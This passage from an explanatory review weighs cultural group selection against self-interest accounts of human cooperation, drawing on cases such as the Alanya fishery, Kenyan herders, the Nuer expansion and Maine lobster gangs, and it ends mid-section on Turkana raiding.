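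Henrich and Boyd argued in their defence that cooperative dilemmas are too varied for people to recognise them all, or in effect that choosy learners make many mistakes. This is plausible for norms that require a small sacrifice, but much less so for norms that require young men to risk their lives, because the danger of battle is obvious.

Enforcement is a better reply because it changes what a selective learner would choose. In the group of 50 described earlier, even the most selective learner would comply, because violators lose far more than they save. The objection is therefore strongest against the older version of cultural group selection, in which believers keep a norm that leaves them worse off. Against the later version, it applies mainly to the punishers, and only weakly, because they lose so little.

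Some critics doubt that culture makes cooperation easier. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural transmission can inhibit the evolution of altruistic helping*, compared two models of cultural group selection with the spread of the same behaviour through genes. In the first model, a custom spreads because its followers survive and have more children, and culture could favour helping more strongly than genes do. In the second, people copy those who earn more, and culture could favour helping less than genes do. This is because when a foreigner copies a custom, the people he copied it from stay where they are and keep competing with one another for imitators. Helping a neighbour then means helping a rival, and harming him may even be an advantage. André, in *Is culture what makes us cooperate?*, praised the paper's clarity and found its results unsurprising.

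Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in 2011 that these models mostly assume that migration reduces the differences between groups faster than cultural change can restore them. In their own models, groups stay different. The two sides disagree about how different real groups are, which modelling can't settle. Neither side found a mistake in the other's mathematics.

### Minds adapted to small groups

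People give blood, pay taxes and give directions to strangers they will never see again. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, describes two camps that try to explain this. One, which includes Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, holds that people evolved a capacity for real altruism under group norms and competition between groups. The other explains this behavior through kinship, reciprocity, reputation and the wish to show off good qualities, and adds that instincts adapted to small groups can misfire in large ones.

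In 2011 the psychologists Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that generosity to strangers can evolve through ordinary reciprocity, because nobody can be certain that a meeting is the last. Suppose a hunter gives food to a stranger. If they never meet again, he loses 1 unit. If they do, the gift starts an exchange of favours that brings him a net gain of 20 units in the long run. On average, he gains by giving whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in 21, or about 5%. Even if he is 90% sure that he will never see the stranger again, his average gain is 1.1 units. Selection would therefore favour people who are generous even when they think a meeting is probably the last.

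The hunter does well on average, so he is not making a mistake. A misfire occurs when people keep the same habits in a place where they no longer benefit from them. In a big city the chance of meeting a stranger again may be far below 5%, but people may still feel the generosity that suited life in a camp. Other feelings can misfire too. People may behave better when they think someone is watching, even if the watcher can't affect their reputation. Qirko notes that religious, military and terrorist organisations in many cultures use uniforms and words for kin to strengthen their recruits' commitment. A man who dies for his "brothers" in the regiment may be acting on feelings that evolved for defending real brothers.

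Boyd and Richerson call this the "big mistake" hypothesis, and they doubt that mistakes can explain thousands of years of large-scale cooperation. The economist Herbert Gintis argued that if cooperation were a misfire, players in experiments would treat single and repeated games alike, and they do not. His argument works against an instinct that ignores circumstances, but not against the bet that Delton and his colleagues describe, under which people should give less, and still give something, when they expect never to meet again.

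The misfire explanation also depends on the size of early human groups. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, infer from living hunter-gatherers that late Ice Age people already lived in societies of a few hundred to a few thousand, where they dealt with many non-relatives under shared norms. If so, selection had time to adjust people's generosity to strangers. But in a society of 1,000, a stranger might still turn up again or know one's cousin, so larger groups weaken the explanation without refuting it.

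Joint projects are harder to explain by individual interest. A hunter can stop giving to a man who never gives back, but if he stops contributing to a dam because one neighbour shirks, everyone who relies on the dam suffers. A habit of helping others in case they return the favour explains gifts between two people much better than it explains irrigation, taxes or war. It also doesn't explain why people with much the same evolved minds have such different norms. Critics of cultural group selection attribute those differences to ecology, history and self-interest. They point out that norms often change quickly, and that even brief exposure to new ones changes how people play cooperation games. If that is typical, norms may not last long enough for competition between groups to select among them.

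Qirko thinks both camps exaggerate how little people know about strangers. People can learn a good deal about someone they have never met from his uniform, job, age group or membership of a warrior society, and they can use this information to judge whether helping him is likely to benefit them. Helping strangers therefore requires neither an instinct for altruism nor frequent mistakes. But a uniform is informative only because somebody stops people who aren't entitled to it from wearing it. Qirko's account explains how self-interested people can cooperate once they have such institutions, but not how the institutions arose.

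### Rules that suit those who enforce them

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that people can often tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and use rewards, punishment or deception to get it. Some people are much better placed to do this than others. A society's rules should therefore reflect who can enforce what, and how far the enforcers' interests overlap with everyone else's.

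In the previous section's models, people may gain nothing from the norm they enforce, and a group can go on burning its food forever. If members enforced norms out of self-interest, they would notice that they all lose by burning food and agree to stop, unless someone powerful benefited from it. Singh and colleagues conclude that enforcement itself influences which norms a group has, so competition between groups explains less.

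They give many examples of people who knew what they were doing when they made a rule. After a dispute over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody could take a horse without asking, and that they would whip anyone who tried to keep one. When colonial control receded on the island of Ambae in Vanuatu, the men of one village discussed what was most likely to cause quarrels and set penalties for it. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) make this ability central to human history, proposing that people moved from small to large societies by negotiating rules that let individuals benefit from cooperation even in a large group of unrelated people.

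#### The fishery at Alanya

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examines how people who share a resource avoid ruining it. She describes about 100 fishers who worked the coast at Alanya in Turkey, mostly in boats of two or three people. In the early 1970s they competed for the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative began trying ways to share the spots, and after more than ten years the fishers had a system that worked.

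Every September they list all the licensed fishers and all the usable sites, which lie far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting sites. Each day, everyone moves one site east until January, then one site west until May. The fish migrate along the coast and back, so reversing the direction gives all the boats an equal chance at them.

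In *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why fishers keep to such a system. The simplest case has two fishers and two sites, a good one worth 14 and a poor one worth 6. If both choose the same site, they split the catch. The table shows what one fisher earns.

| What he does | The other is at the good site | The other is at the poor site |
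|---|---|---|
| Fishes the good site | 7 | 14 |
| Fishes the poor site | 6 | 3 |

Each fisher catches more at the good site, whatever the other does. Both therefore go there and catch 14 between them, when they could have caught 20 by separating. Drawing lots for the season doesn't solve this, because the loser can still raise his catch from 6 to 7 by moving to the good site.

Daily rotation can make breaking the rule a net loss. If the numbers are one day's catch, two fishers who take turns average 10 a day each. A fisher who breaks the rule on his bad day gains 1, but if this ends the arrangement, he loses 7 the next day, when he would have had the good site to himself. The fisher whose turn it was also loses 7 on the day of the breach. In the real fishery, a man who stayed at a good site would take fish from a different neighbour every day.

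The norm is costly in the sense used here, because a fisher who breaks it on a bad day does better than one who follows it, until somebody responds. But enforcing it takes hardly any extra effort. The fisher with a right to the best site is sure to arrive early, so he sees any intruder and has good reason to drive him off. The others support him because they will want the same protection on their own good days. Ostrom reports that the few violations were easy to settle in the coffeehouse, though the ecologist Fikret Berkes says offenders were sometimes threatened with violence. Nobody has to punish against his own interest for the good of the group, so the problem of second-order free riders hardly arises.

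This account involves no competition between groups. The fishers saw a problem, tried out solutions for ten years and kept the one that worked. Kaivanto finds similar lotteries in Newfoundland, on the French Mediterranean coast, and in South India and Sri Lanka. People who fish from fixed sites probably tend to find the same solution on their own, since it is unlikely that all of these communities copied one another.

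Alanya is a favourable case, however. The group was small, the fishing sites did not move, and detecting a cheat took no effort. The state also supported the fishers. It licensed them and gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and each year the fishers gave a copy of the list to the mayor and police. A defender of cultural group selection could say that competition between societies had produced these institutions long before. That may be true, but it is a convenient defence because it could be made about almost any modern example.

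The failures Ostrom describes are more useful for comparing the theories. She stresses that some groups escape such traps while others go on destroying the resources they depend on, and her book discusses two Turkish fisheries with persistent problems. If people can usually negotiate good rules, these failures need explaining. Ostrom suggests that members may be unable to communicate or trust one another, powerful people may profit from the existing situation, or outside authorities may prevent change. These explanations are all compatible with self-interest. Henrich and Boyd would also expect failures, because in their models a group that starts with too few punishers stays as it is.

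#### Rules that serve the powerful

Singh and colleagues expect rules to favour people who can enforce their wishes much more easily than others. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages treated lineages as equals, while others ranked them under a chief. In the ranked networks, people unrelated to the chief had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against high-ranking people required more compensation. Villagers in the equal networks owed their headmen no tribute. Ships differed in a similar way. The law let merchant captains use force on behalf of the owners, and the rules on their ships were autocratic. Pirates owned their ships together, no law gave any one of them that power, and their rules were more democratic.

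Rulers can still make rules that benefit everyone if they share in the benefit. The Incas used a labour tax, the *mit'a*, to support the king and the priests, but also to build cities and run a postal service. The Spanish, whose interests overlapped less with the population's, used it to send a seventh of each community's adult men to silver and mercury mines.

A change in people's circumstances can also change which norms they benefit from enforcing. Hunters who can't store meat insure themselves by giving it away and receiving some later. When people begin to store food, sharing norms usually weaken. The Tsimane of Bolivia seem to be an exception, because greater involvement in markets did not weaken their sharing. Singh and colleagues explain that the market did not protect Tsimane households from ordinary risks and sometimes exposed them to new ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but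 it shows how easily the hypothesis can be adjusted to fit an awkward result afterwards.

Most of this evidence consists of examples chosen to illustrate the hypothesis. Some is more systematic, such as the anthropologist Irving Goldman's comparison of 19 Polynesian societies, in which societies with stronger rulers had rules that moved more food and land to the elite. But explaining norms by power leaves open where the power comes from. A chief can whip a horse thief only if other men help him or at least stand aside, and they may do so because of a norm of obeying chiefs. Singh and colleagues treat the distribution of power as given, though they admit that rules can change it.

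Richerson and Henrich have two main replies to accounts of this kind. The first, which Henrich made in 2013 with Maciej Chudek and Wanying Zhao, is that people are bad at foreseeing the effects of complicated institutions. The fishers of Alanya needed ten years to organise 100 people who could watch one another, and nobody could have planned a state religion or a legal system in the same way. In the second, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues mention the view that people in simpler societies may bargain their way to good arrangements, but they doubt that any alternative to cultural group selection easily explains the institutions of large societies. Bargaining in a large society itself requires cooperation, and each person would prefer to leave the work to others. Singh and colleagues answer that people gain by punishing together, because others prefer partners who have shown themselves willing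 to do it. They add that this should work less well in groups whose members depend less on one another, so large anonymous societies remain hard for their account to explain.

### Does "group selection" explain anything?

In a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the term "group selection" adds nothing to ordinary history and psychology. Natural selection explains how things can look designed without a designer, because genes copy themselves with random errors and some copies do better than others. Societies don't copy themselves like this, and their customs often do have designers. Pinker thinks historians can describe a well-organised empire conquering its neighbours without calling it selection. He also doubted that armies win because soldiers are willing to sacrifice themselves. Many fight because rulers force, pay or deceive them.

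Richerson, Baldini and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by stating what cultural group selection requires. People must learn norms from one another reliably enough to pass them on, groups must differ in their norms, and those differences must often decide which groups succeed. The theory doesn't require norms to arise from random errors, so a norm invented on purpose can still spread because the groups that adopted it did well. They accept that the theory fails if any of these conditions does not hold. This answers the charge that the term is empty, since a historian describing one conquest makes no such general claim. But it doesn't answer Pinker's point about armies, because a group that wins by coercing its soldiers meets all the conditions. The process would then favour effective coercion even if the soldiers gained nothing from it.

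When the article appeared, commentators also objected to its division of success into a part within groups and a part between them. Suppose a better fishing hook raises its user's success from 10 to 11, wherever he lives and whatever his neighbours use. In group A 80% of people use it, and in group B 20% do. After one round, the share of users in the whole population rises from 50% to 52.4%. The Price equation assigns 0.9 of these 2.4 percentage points to selection between groups, because group A has more users and so a higher average success. Yet the hook does nothing for the group beyond what it does for each user. A positive figure for selection between groups therefore does not show that a trait spread because it helped groups.

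The figure can also mislead when a group's success has another cause. If group A lives on richer land, its members may have more children and may also share more, because they have more to share. Sharing would then be correlated with success without causing it. To show that group competition caused a norm to spread, researchers would have to compare similar people in groups with different norms, and rule out land, weapons and other advantages as explanations. The same applies to the invented groups in the first section, where cooperation helped the group only by assumption. Defenders of the theory can accept this, since they rely on evidence about real groups as well as on the equation.

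The commentators also disagreed with Richerson, Baldini and colleagues about the burden of proof. Biologists already know that kinship, reciprocity and reputation produce cooperation in many species, so in the critics' view, anyone who proposes a further process must first show that these are not enough. Price (2008) reviewed research on strong reciprocity, a supposed human readiness to reward cooperators and punish cheats even at a personal loss. Price found useful data in this research but no convincing case that human cooperation required group selection.

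Richerson and colleagues disagree. They write that nobody doubts the familiar processes exist, and that the question is whether they are sufficient for societies as large as ours. An explanation that works for chimpanzees or small bands should not, in their view, automatically be the default for cities. This seems fair, but it supports their own explanation less than they suggest. They admit that they cannot say precisely how much cultural group selection contributes compared with the other processes, and the lack of a complete alternative does not show that their explanation is right.

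### Where the two sides still disagree

Both sides accept that people learn norms from one another and that enforcement can make cooperation worthwhile. Singh and colleagues say explicitly that cultural group selection occurs, and they describe cases where it works together with self-interest. For example, self-interest explains why the Chinese state of Qin adopted the minister Shang Yang's reforms, which weakened the slave-owning aristocracy and benefited a rising class of landlords. The reforms also let Qin mobilise far more of its resources, and they spread as it conquered its neighbours and founded the first unified Chinese empire.

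What remains is a disagreement about three matters of fact. One is how far groups differ in their norms, and for how long.

The critics also disagree with Henrich and Boyd about why people punish. Henrich and Boyd expect some people to punish even when they would do slightly better by leaving it to others, while the critics expect punishers to gain something from it, such as a good reputation, a better bargain or an undisturbed fishing site.

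The third question is which norms spread. Competition between groups should favour norms that make groups stronger, even when rulers oppose them, while self-interested enforcement should favour whatever suits the people able to impose it. The predictions differ most clearly when a change would strengthen a society but threaten the people in charge. According to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Nicholas I of Russia blocked factories and railways because they might bring peasants together in cities, where they could organise against him. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that rulers' interests can stop a useful institution from spreading. A defender of cultural group selection would ask what later happened to the countries that refused to change.

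## Whether groups differ enough and replace one another fast enough

Competition between groups can spread a costly norm only if the groups differ enough, and how much they must differ depends on the norm's benefit to the group and its cost to the individual.

Let $G$ be the gain to the group, meaning how much higher its members' average success is when everyone follows the norm than when nobody does. Let $C$ be the cost to the individual, meaning how much worse a follower does than a violator in the same group. Selection between groups can act only on the variation that lies between groups, so it makes the norm more common in proportion to $F_{ST} \times G$. Selection within groups acts on the rest of the variation and makes the norm less common in proportion to $(1-F_{ST}) \times C$. The norm spreads if the gain is larger than the loss, that is, if

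$$\frac{G}{C} > \frac{1-F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}$$

In the example of the two groups, average success is 14 when everyone cooperates and 10 when nobody does, so $G$ is 4, while $C$ is 1. $F_{ST}$ is 0.36, which makes the right-hand side 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Cooperation spreads because $G/C$ is 4, which is more than 1.8. If $F_{ST}$ fell below 0.2, the right-hand side would rise above 4 and cooperation would decline. If $b$ is the benefit of cooperation and $c$ is its cost, then $G = b-c$ and $C = c$, and the condition becomes $F_{ST}\,b > c$, which is a form of Hamilton's rule.

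### How much real groups differ

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups, using the World Values Survey of attitudes and beliefs in many countries to measure culture. Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, puts their median $F_{ST}$ values, about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes, into the condition. The group's gain must then be at least 14.15 times the individual's cost for survey answers and 311.5 times for genes.

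In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured cultural differences on a smaller scale, among herders in northern Kenya. They also cite a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest $F_{ST}$ was 0.002.

| Groups compared | $F_{ST}$ | $G/C$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
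| Genes, adjacent ethnic groups in Congo (largest value) | 0.002 | 499 |
| Genes, neighbouring populations (median) | 0.003 | 311.5 |
| Norms, clans and territorial sections in Kenya | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Survey answers, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 14.2 |
| Norms, ethnic groups in Kenya | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

Suppose that following a norm lowers a person's success by 1%. If the tendency to follow it were genetic, the norm would have to raise the group's average success by more than 300% to spread between typical neighbours. If people learned it from others, a rise of a little over 14% would be enough. Learning therefore lowers the required ratio a great deal, but 14 is still hard to reach. The norm in the two-group example, with a ratio of 4, would die out if the groups differed only as much as neighbouring countries typically do. Of the groups in the table,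 only the most different ethnic groups in Kenya differ enough for it to spread.

The genetic figures describe people living now, and Ice Age groups may have differed more. The economist Samuel Bowles used an $F_{ST}$ of 0.076 for ancestral foragers when he argued that selection between groups could have acted on human genes. At that value, the required ratio is only about 12. Bell and colleagues doubted that data from living populations support such a high figure, though they agreed that chance would have made small ancient groups more different. Nobody knows how large the cultural differences were in that period either. Archaeologists can compare tools and pottery, but these are a poor guide to norms such as how people treated deserters.

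Enforcement makes the condition much easier to meet because it lowers $C$. In the group of 50 described earlier, a member who leaves the punishing to others gains only about 0.025 a round, while a group that enforces cooperation earns about 3.8 more per member than a group that enforces nothing. The ratio is roughly 150, so an $F_{ST}$ of 0.007 would be enough. That is about a tenth of the median for neighbouring countries, though the figure is rough because one more punisher doesn't always add the same amount to the group's success. Measured cultural differences may therefore be large enough to sustain punishment where violations are rare, even though they are too small to sustain most sacrifices without enforcement.

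### Opinions and behaviour

These calculations rely on the answers people give to interviewers. People in two countries could agree that tax evasion is wrong while the countries differ greatly in how many people evade tax, because only one of them punishes evaders. The survey would then understate the difference that matters for group selection. It could also overstate that difference, because countries differ in wealth, schooling and age, which all affect people's answers. If people's opinions change as they grow richer, a difference in opinion between two countries may not come from anything people learned from their neighbours.

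The condition depends on the $F_{ST}$ of a particular norm, which an average over many questions can also hide. In other surveys, the values run from about 0.01 to more than 0.6, depending on the question and the groups. The choice of groups matters just as much. On the World Values Survey, only about 1 to 2% of the variation in norms lies between ethnic groups in the same country, so the required ratio there is between about 50 and 100. Researchers can also calculate $F_{ST}$ wherever they draw the line between groups, even where there are no distinct groups that could compete. If norms change gradually from one valley to the next, people at the two ends of a region may differ greatly with no boundary between them.

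Some researchers have measured behaviour instead. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* uses $F_{ST}$ to compare wine growers in three Californian regions by which of 44 practices they had adopted. Kristopher Smith, Coren Apicella and colleagues reported in 2018 that camps of Hadza foragers in Tanzania differed in how much their members gave in a public goods game, even though people kept moving between camps. Their finding supports a main claim of cultural group selection, that groups can remain different while exchanging members.

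*How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* examines the same claim at the language border in Switzerland. People on the two sides are nearly identical genetically and live in constant contact, yet they still make different choices about health and having children. These choices affect how many descendants people have, so one might expect individual interest to make both sides behave alike. The finding concerns family decisions, however, and a custom can survive migration without requiring any sacrifice.

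### When the benefit depends on how many follow the norm

The threshold also assumes that a follower always bears the same cost and always adds the same amount to the group's success. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, point out that many norms work differently, and they work out how $F_{ST}$ affects a norm's spread when a person's gain from a behaviour depends on how common it is in the group.

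Enforced norms are of this kind, since a member of the group of 50 does better by complying and punishing only if enough others do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Leaving aside people who comply but never punish, a punisher does better than a violator if more than about 46% of the others in the group are punishers.

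If only 10% of the population are punishers and people fall into groups at random, most punishers live among violators and do badly. By Beheim and Bell's method, their numbers grow only if $F_{ST}$ is above about 0.4, which is high enough that a typical punisher has many others in his group. Once 40% of people are punishers, an $F_{ST}$ of 0.09 is enough, and above 46% they increase even if all groups are alike. Enforcement therefore requires large differences between groups to get started, but small ones or none once punishers are common.

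Larger differences between groups can also slow the spread of a good norm. Suppose traders use one of two systems of weights. A trader using the better system earns 6 times the share of his neighbours who use it, and a trader using the worse one earns 4 times the share who use that one. If 30% of traders use the better system, it spreads only when $F_{ST}$ is above a third. If 70% use it, it always spreads, but more slowly the more groups differ, because in some places nearly everyone uses the worse system and does reasonably well with it. Large differences between groups can also do harm when people in the same group benefit from doing different things. Whale hunters in the Indonesian village of Lamalera need a harpooner, a helmsman, a carpenter and a blacksmith, so a village of only harpooners next to a village of only blacksmiths would catch very little.

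Beheim and Bell find that greater differences between groups always help a norm in dilemmas like the stag hunt, where everyone gains when more people follow it. Most of the costly norms in disputes about human cooperation are of this kind, so the old condition correctly implies that greater differences help them, even where its numbers are wrong. But a high $F_{ST}$ for language, dress or marriage customs is weak evidence that competition between groups produced them.

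If groups have already settled on different norms, the condition is easy to meet. When 95% of people follow a norm in half of the groups and 5% follow it in the rest, $F_{ST}$ is 0.81 and the required ratio is only 0.23. The outcome then depends on whether the better groups replace the others, and how long that takes.

### Herders in northern Kenya

Handley and Mathew tested whether people's willingness to cooperate with outsiders follows these cultural differences. They worked with the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, four ethnic groups who herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats in dry country. In the dry season, different communities need the same pastures and wells. They sometimes agree to share, but they also steal one another's animals or send large armed raids that drive the losers off the land.

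Handley and Mathew illustrate the prediction with an example. Suppose members of one population may not steal livestock from anyone who keeps the same rule, while members of another may steal from anyone except their relatives. Herders in the second population lose animals to one another, so it should shrink, lose people to its neighbour or adopt its neighbour's rule. In the long run, norms should therefore require people to help, or at least not to harm, those who share their culture. Willingness to cooperate should fall as $F_{ST}$ between two groups rises.

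To measure cultural differences, the researchers read out 49 statements about how people should behave, and 759 people from nine clans agreed or disagreed with each. Ten concerned cooperation, nine crime and punishment, nine raiding, and ten family life. The other eleven described customs that mark group membership. To measure cooperation, the researchers told participants 16 short stories about somebody who could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the main character's clan for some participants, to a different clan for others, and to a different ethnic group for the rest. Participants said whether the main character had done the right thing.

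The result agreed with the prediction. In Handley and Mathew's statistical model, raising $F_{ST}$ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would approve of cooperating. Geographic distance had no significant effect. When they calculated $F_{ST}$ separately for each kind of norm, differences over raiding predicted cooperation most strongly, and the only others with a significant effect were differences in customs that mark membership. Participants approved most of helping in the stories about giving relief food to a hungry woman and taking an injured man to hospital, and their approval in these cases fell least when the stranger was an outsider. They were least willing to approve of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

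Distance is nevertheless a serious rival explanation. It correlates with $F_{ST}$ at 0.93, so the groups that differ most also tend to live farthest apart, and a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of distance from that of cultural difference. Handley and Mathew reply that differences over raiding predict cooperation best and correlate least with distance, at 0.63. They suggest that distance makes cultures diverge and that competition between them then shapes norms of cooperation. This is possible, but people who trade, marry and share wells with their neighbours may also come to agree with them. Cooperation would then produce similarity, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

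The test is weaker still because Handley and Mathew assigned the same $F_{ST}$, the average over all six pairs of ethnic groups, to everyone whose story involved a stranger from an unspecified other ethnic group. The main result therefore compares people's attitudes to their own clan, to other clans and to foreigners in general. Nearly every theory of human cooperation predicts that people will favour their own ethnic group. It would be more informative to test whether the Turkana are kinder to the culturally closer of two foreign peoples.

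The study contains one comparison of that sort, and the result is the opposite of what cultural group selection predicts. The researchers asked the Rendille about the Samburu because the two peoples have an unusual friendship and do not raid each other. The Rendille approved of cooperating with Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and weak and depend on the Samburu's goodwill, and that elders may have worked out the norm deliberately. Critics who explain norms by self-interest would give the same explanation.

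The strongest argument against those critics is that raiding is so deadly. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people made the rules that benefited them, it would seem obvious to forbid raids on foreigners too. Handley and Mathew conclude that competition between groups explains why the ban covers only fellow Turkana. But a treaty needs people on each side who can restrain the young men who gain cattle by raiding, and people may find it much easier to punish a fellow Turkana than a Samburu. Bargaining among self-interested people could therefore produce the same limited ban.

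### Centuries of replacement

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea to study how quickly groups replace one another. Small societies there had fought one another until colonial governments suppressed warfare. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of local groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region. The victors rarely killed everyone. Survivors usually fled to relatives and friends elsewhere, and their group ceased to exist as a unit.

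A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Suppose 10% of groups have a useful norm and never break up, while a fixed proportion of the others break up in each generation. The surviving groups divide to fill the empty land, and the new groups keep the norms of the groups they came from. If a generation lasts 25 years, the norm takes the following time to reach 90% of groups.

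| Groups without the norm that break up per generation | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 272 | 6,800 |
| 10% | 42 | 1,040 |
| 31.3% | 12 | 290 |

The calculation favors the theory because it assumes that no group with the norm ever breaks up, whereas real groups also fail through disease, drought and bad luck in battle. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a single norm that benefits groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. They concluded that replacement is too slow to explain rapid cultural change and that anthropologists should not assume most customs are good for the group. Group replacement could still help explain the growth of large societies over several thousand years.

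The New Guinea reports show how often groups disappeared, but they don't show that differences in norms decided which ones did. The expansion of the Nuer is better evidence for that. The Nuer and the Dinka both herd cattle in what is now South Sudan. Between about 1820 and 1880, the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking land from the Dinka. In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traces this expansion to differences in custom. A Nuer man had to give his bride's family more cattle than a Dinka man did, so the Nuer kept larger herds and needed more pasture. The Nuer also traced obligations through long lines of descent, so distant kin could combine into large raiding parties. The Dinka organised themselves around people who camped together, and they could usually gather fewer fighters.

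The Nuer absorbed tens of thousands of Dinka, who took up Nuer customs. Many people, and their genes, moved between the groups, but the two cultures remained distinct, much as Boyd and Richerson's theory requires. The Dinka who remained separate didn't copy the Nuer way of organising for war, though they had strong reason to, so it may have been too complicated for outsiders to imitate.

It is less clear that the winning norms were costly. A young Nuer who went raiding could bring home the cattle he needed to marry, so much of the fighting served the fighters' own interests. The duty to help distant kinsmen is a better example of a costly norm, since a man could have stayed home and let others seize the pasture. Kelly's explanation also rests on a single expansion, and historians cannot observe what would have happened with different bridewealth.

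Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues (2013) used a much larger set of cases in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*. They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 on a map divided into squares 100 kilometres wide. Every farming square began as an independent community. Communities could acquire costly institutions that helped hold large states together, but lost them more easily than they gained them. States attacked their neighbours, and a conquered community sometimes had to adopt the victor's institutions. Warfare became more intense as military technology such as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe.

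The researchers then compared the simulated states with large historical states. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, while a version without the spread of military technology explained only 16%.

This is a good fit for a simple model of half the world over 3,000 years, but the historical data record where large states were, not the norms of the people in them. The fall from 65% to 16% is strong evidence that cavalry mattered, but much weaker evidence that costly institutions spread because they helped societies to win. Even without such institutions, rulers with horses who conquered their neighbours, taxed them and paid soldiers from the proceeds would probably have built their empires in much the same places.

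### Change within a generation

People often change the way they cooperate far faster than groups replace one another. The fishers of Alanya reorganised their fishery in little more than ten years, too short a time for one village to conquer another. Fast change also weakens the effect of replacement on norms where replacement does occur. If 10% of groups break up in each 25-year generation, the average group lasts about 250 years. A group that changes a norm every 25 years will have had about ten versions of it by the time it breaks up, so the breakup will select only weakly against any one version.

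Some norms last long enough for group replacement to act on them. Carmela Guglielmino and colleagues (1995) compared 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs closely followed the history of the societies' languages, which suggests that people had inherited these customs from a common ancestral society. Robert Walker and colleagues (2012) estimated that customs in several areas of life usually changed fewer than five times in 10,000 years in the Tupi-speaking societies of South America. Replacement could plausibly act on kinship norms, as it seems to have done among the Nuer, but not on a rule about fishing spots.

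Defenders of cultural group selection explain norms that change quickly through imitation and migration, which do not require any group to disappear. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, looked for this faster process in a modern industry. Lobsters move little, so a group that controls a stretch of sea floor can keep most of the benefit of looking after it. In Maine a fisherman needs a state licence and, in practice, the acceptance of a "harbor gang", the men who fish from one harbour. Gangs have eight to about 50 boats. They claim territories that the law does not recognise, and if warnings fail they destroy intruders' traps, which is a crime and often leads to retaliation.

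Defending the territory is a public good for the gang. All its members catch more if outsiders stay away, while those who cut outsiders' traps risk injury, lost equipment and prosecution. At first, individuals and families controlled the water next to their land. As lobstering grew more common after 1900, this became unworkable and fishermen began to defend territory together. Engines, which arrived in the 1920s, let them travel farther and brought neighbouring gangs into conflict. Joint defence appears to have spread along the coast within a few decades.

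There is fairly direct evidence that gangs of Maine lobster fishermen compete. Around 1960, men from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began setting traps at its mouth, where men from two other harbours fished. After years of trap cutting, the newcomers had turned much of the outer bay into a shared area, and the men who had fished there before lost heavily. A gang with more aggressive norms had gained fishing territory, but the losing gangs still existed.

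The case for imitation is much weaker. Waring and Acheson think it extremely likely that gangs learned tactics from one another, but they report no direct evidence. Fishermen who dealt with the same lobsters, engines and intruders could have developed similar tactics independently, as fishers in Turkey, Newfoundland and India seem to have done with their lotteries. Some of the division of labour also fits the critics' account, because older men with high standing often leave the dangerous work to younger, "wilder" members and still get better access to good fishing areas.

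The limits on traps show more clearly how a new rule begins. From the 1950s, members of most gangs competed by setting more and more traps. A man who set fewer would have lost part of his catch to the others, so the gang had to change together. The state legislature failed for decades to pass a limit because fishermen in different regions wanted different numbers. In the 1970s four islands set their own limits. Island gangs are small, admit few outsiders and talk often enough to reach a consensus, conditions that should make bargaining easiest for self-interested people. In 1995 a state law created seven zones, each with an elected council, and most of the zones later adopted trap limits and restrictions on new entrants.

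Bargaining can explain why the islands adopted limits first, and a defender of cultural group selection can explain the later spread as others copying them. To tell copying from independent invention, researchers would need to know whether the councils that adopted limits later had seen them work elsewhere, and whether they would have chosen the same rule without that example.

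## Whether people pay to uphold norms

Henrich and Boyd expect people who enforce norms, such as the Maine lobstermen who cut intruders' traps, to lose slightly by doing so, while the critics expect them to get something back. Fieldworkers can seldom measure what punishers gain. Experimenters can design games in which punishers gain nothing, but players may act on habits that benefit them outside the laboratory.

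### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, looked for enforcement in the cattle raids of the Turkana, where fighting is dangerous and nobody can conscript soldiers. The research plan recorded in the grants database Grantome was to compare four explanations of why men risk their lives in war. The men might fear punishment, want a reputation as cooperators, hope to impress potential mates, or be helping their relatives.

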